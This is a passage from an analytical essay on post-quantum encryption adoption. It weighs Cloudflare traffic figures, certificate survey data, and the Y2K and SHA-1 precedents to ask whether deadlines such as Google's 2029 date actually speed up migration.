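The site's owner has done nothing and may not know. Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) announced only in September 2026 that customers could see this information in their ordinary traffic reports. Cloudflare left owners out intentionally. Trey Guinn of Cloudflare told Caballar (2026), in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*, that about a quarter of the internet flows through the company and that it wanted to upgrade "the default cryptography used by the whole internet".

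The 57% also covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. If Cloudflare doesn't have a copy of the page, it has to fetch it from the owner's server over a second connection, which may still use the old cryptography. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) points out that Cloudflare measures the two connections in different units, so readers can't combine the figures into one percentage. Defaults affect the second connection too. According to a summary on Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238*, Cloudflare now tests which methods a customer's server supports and uses a post-quantum one wherever it can.

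Certificates have changed far less, because somebody has to replace them. In DigiCert's survey, 7% of organisations had converted more than half of their certificates, up less than two percentage points in a year. The 57% is a share of connections rather than organisations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large and is consistent with the extra work that certificates require. An organisation that wants new certificates has to find a supplier and check that every program relying on them can read the new signatures.

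Nobody publishes a comparable figure for internal systems, such as the connections between a bank's own databases or the controllers in a factory, and browser updates don't reach most of them. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to how well organisations have prepared, but it shows that a few companies can protect a great deal of traffic without persuading millions of website owners to act. For web encryption, it may matter more that a date convinces the people who run the browsers and large networks than that it convinces most organisations. Cloudflare began work on post-quantum cryptography in 2017, so it needed little convincing.

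### The year 2000 and SHA-1

The year 2000 bug is the usual example of an effective deadline. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat*, writes that organisations largely averted the crisis by spending $300 billion on repairs. Some of that money may have gone on systems that would have worked without repairs, but the date clearly got organisations to act.

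The calendar set the deadline of 1 January 2000, not a forecast or a regulator, so no manager could hope that it would slip by ten years. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, which is far more convincing than a probability. If a company did nothing, it and its customers would soon have found out. None of this holds for a code-breaking quantum computer. The year 2000 repair therefore shows that organisations can carry out a huge technical change when the deadline is certain, but not that they would do so for a 17% chance.

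SHA-1 is a closer comparison, because nobody knew when it would break. It is a hash function that produces a fingerprint of a certificate, and the certificate authority signs only that fingerprint. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same fingerprint and get the harmless one signed, the signature is also valid for the other. Cryptographers had known since 2005 that SHA-1 was weaker than intended, but many websites still relied on it in November 2013, when Microsoft announced plans to phase it out.

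Other browser makers then set their own dates. Ivezic recounts that by early 2017 Chrome, Firefox and Edge had stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates. On 23 February 2017, researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google published the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Most of the web had already moved off SHA-1, although site operators had not known when such a demonstration would come.

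Ivezic concludes that the deadlines made organisations act, and the order of events supports this. Ivezic describes companies that spent 2014 and 2015 arguing about whether the attack was feasible and then had to rush, while others treated the change as routine maintenance and finished calmly. This is a plausible account from someone who has run corporate security, but it includes no figures.

Unlike a forecast, the browser makers' dates also carried a penalty. If a website missed one, browsers would show its visitors a security warning, and the owner would lose business on a known day even if nobody ever broke SHA-1. A few companies could impose this penalty on almost every public website. They could do the same for certificates that use RSA or elliptic curves, but not for a factory's controllers or a hospital's archive. Replacing a certificate in 2016 also removed the danger from SHA-1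 completely, whereas new encryption doesn't protect messages that have already been recorded.

### After Google's 2029 date

Several plans changed after Google announced its 2029 deadline in March 2026. Cloudflare moved its target to 2029, and DigiCert reports that Microsoft committed to a similar strategy. Valsorda dropped a plan to leave signatures until later. In June, the US government brought its main deadlines forward to 2030 and 2031. If these changes were responses to Google's announcement, one company's deadline had a large effect.

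A summary on Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466* attributes Cloudflare's move to recent advances in quantum hardware and software rather than to Google's deadline. Google's new estimate for breaking ECC-256 and Oratomic's design with 10,000 atoms appeared at about the same time as the deadline. Anyone who read those papers had a reason to hurry whether or not Google had set a date, and Google was presumably reacting to some of the same research. The order of the two companies' announcements therefore doesn't show that one caused the other to move.

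On 3 December, Cloudflare changed its target for finishing the migration again, from 2029 to 2027. It says that research accelerated by AI has made migrating more urgent (Cloudflare, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI announced similar targets two days later. All three companies had made or been told about new findings on cryptography, and none needed a new forecast for quantum computers to change its plans. This is good evidence that technical news can lead a well-informed company to change its deadline by years. But these companies have unusually strong security teams, and a hospital with three IT staff may respond differently.

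Web traffic gives no sign of a jump after March. InfoQ (2025) reports that post-quantum encryption covered 29% of human web traffic at the start of 2025, and Cloudflare (2025) put the share at 52% in its review of that year. That is a rise of about two percentage points a month before Google had announced its date. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of all requests also rose by about two points a month:

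$$\frac{57.3 - 32.0}{12} \approx 2.1$$

The comparison is rough because the later figures include automated programs and half of that year came before March. Growth may also have slowed without Google's announcement, since the browsers easiest to update had already changed. Still, the obvious explanation for a steady rise is that people kept updating their browsers.

Certificates should be a better test, since organisations must decide to replace them, but DigiCert ran its survey only two months after Google's announcement. Few organisations can approve a budget and replace most of their certificates in that time. By the next survey, respondents will also have heard about the executive order, NIST's final timetable and the NSA's December notice, so any of these could have caused an increase.

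Announcements are also a biased sample, because companies publish blog posts when they move their deadlines forward but not when they read about Google's date and change nothing. A company can move its deadline without spending much until the work starts, so a better measure would be how much each company spends or how many systems it converts in the following year.

A comparison group would help to separate the effect of a date from everything else. Suppose that 40% of the companies that follow Google's announcements closely had an inventory before March, and 55% have one a year later. In a similar group that pays no attention to Google, the share goes from 40% to 52%. The estimated effect of the announcement is then

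$$(55 - 40) - (52 - 40) = 3 \text{ points}$$

and not 15. Even this assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is doubtful, because companies that follow Google closely probably follow the research too.

An experiment could avoid that problem. A firm such as DigiCert could randomly divide its customers into three groups. The first would get a forecast, the second the same forecast with an estimate of how long migration takes, and the third only instructions for making an inventory. Six months later, the firm could count how many customers in each group had made one. This would test, at little cost, whether real organisations act without being given an exaggerated date. The surveys and studies that companies and governments have published so far include no such trial.
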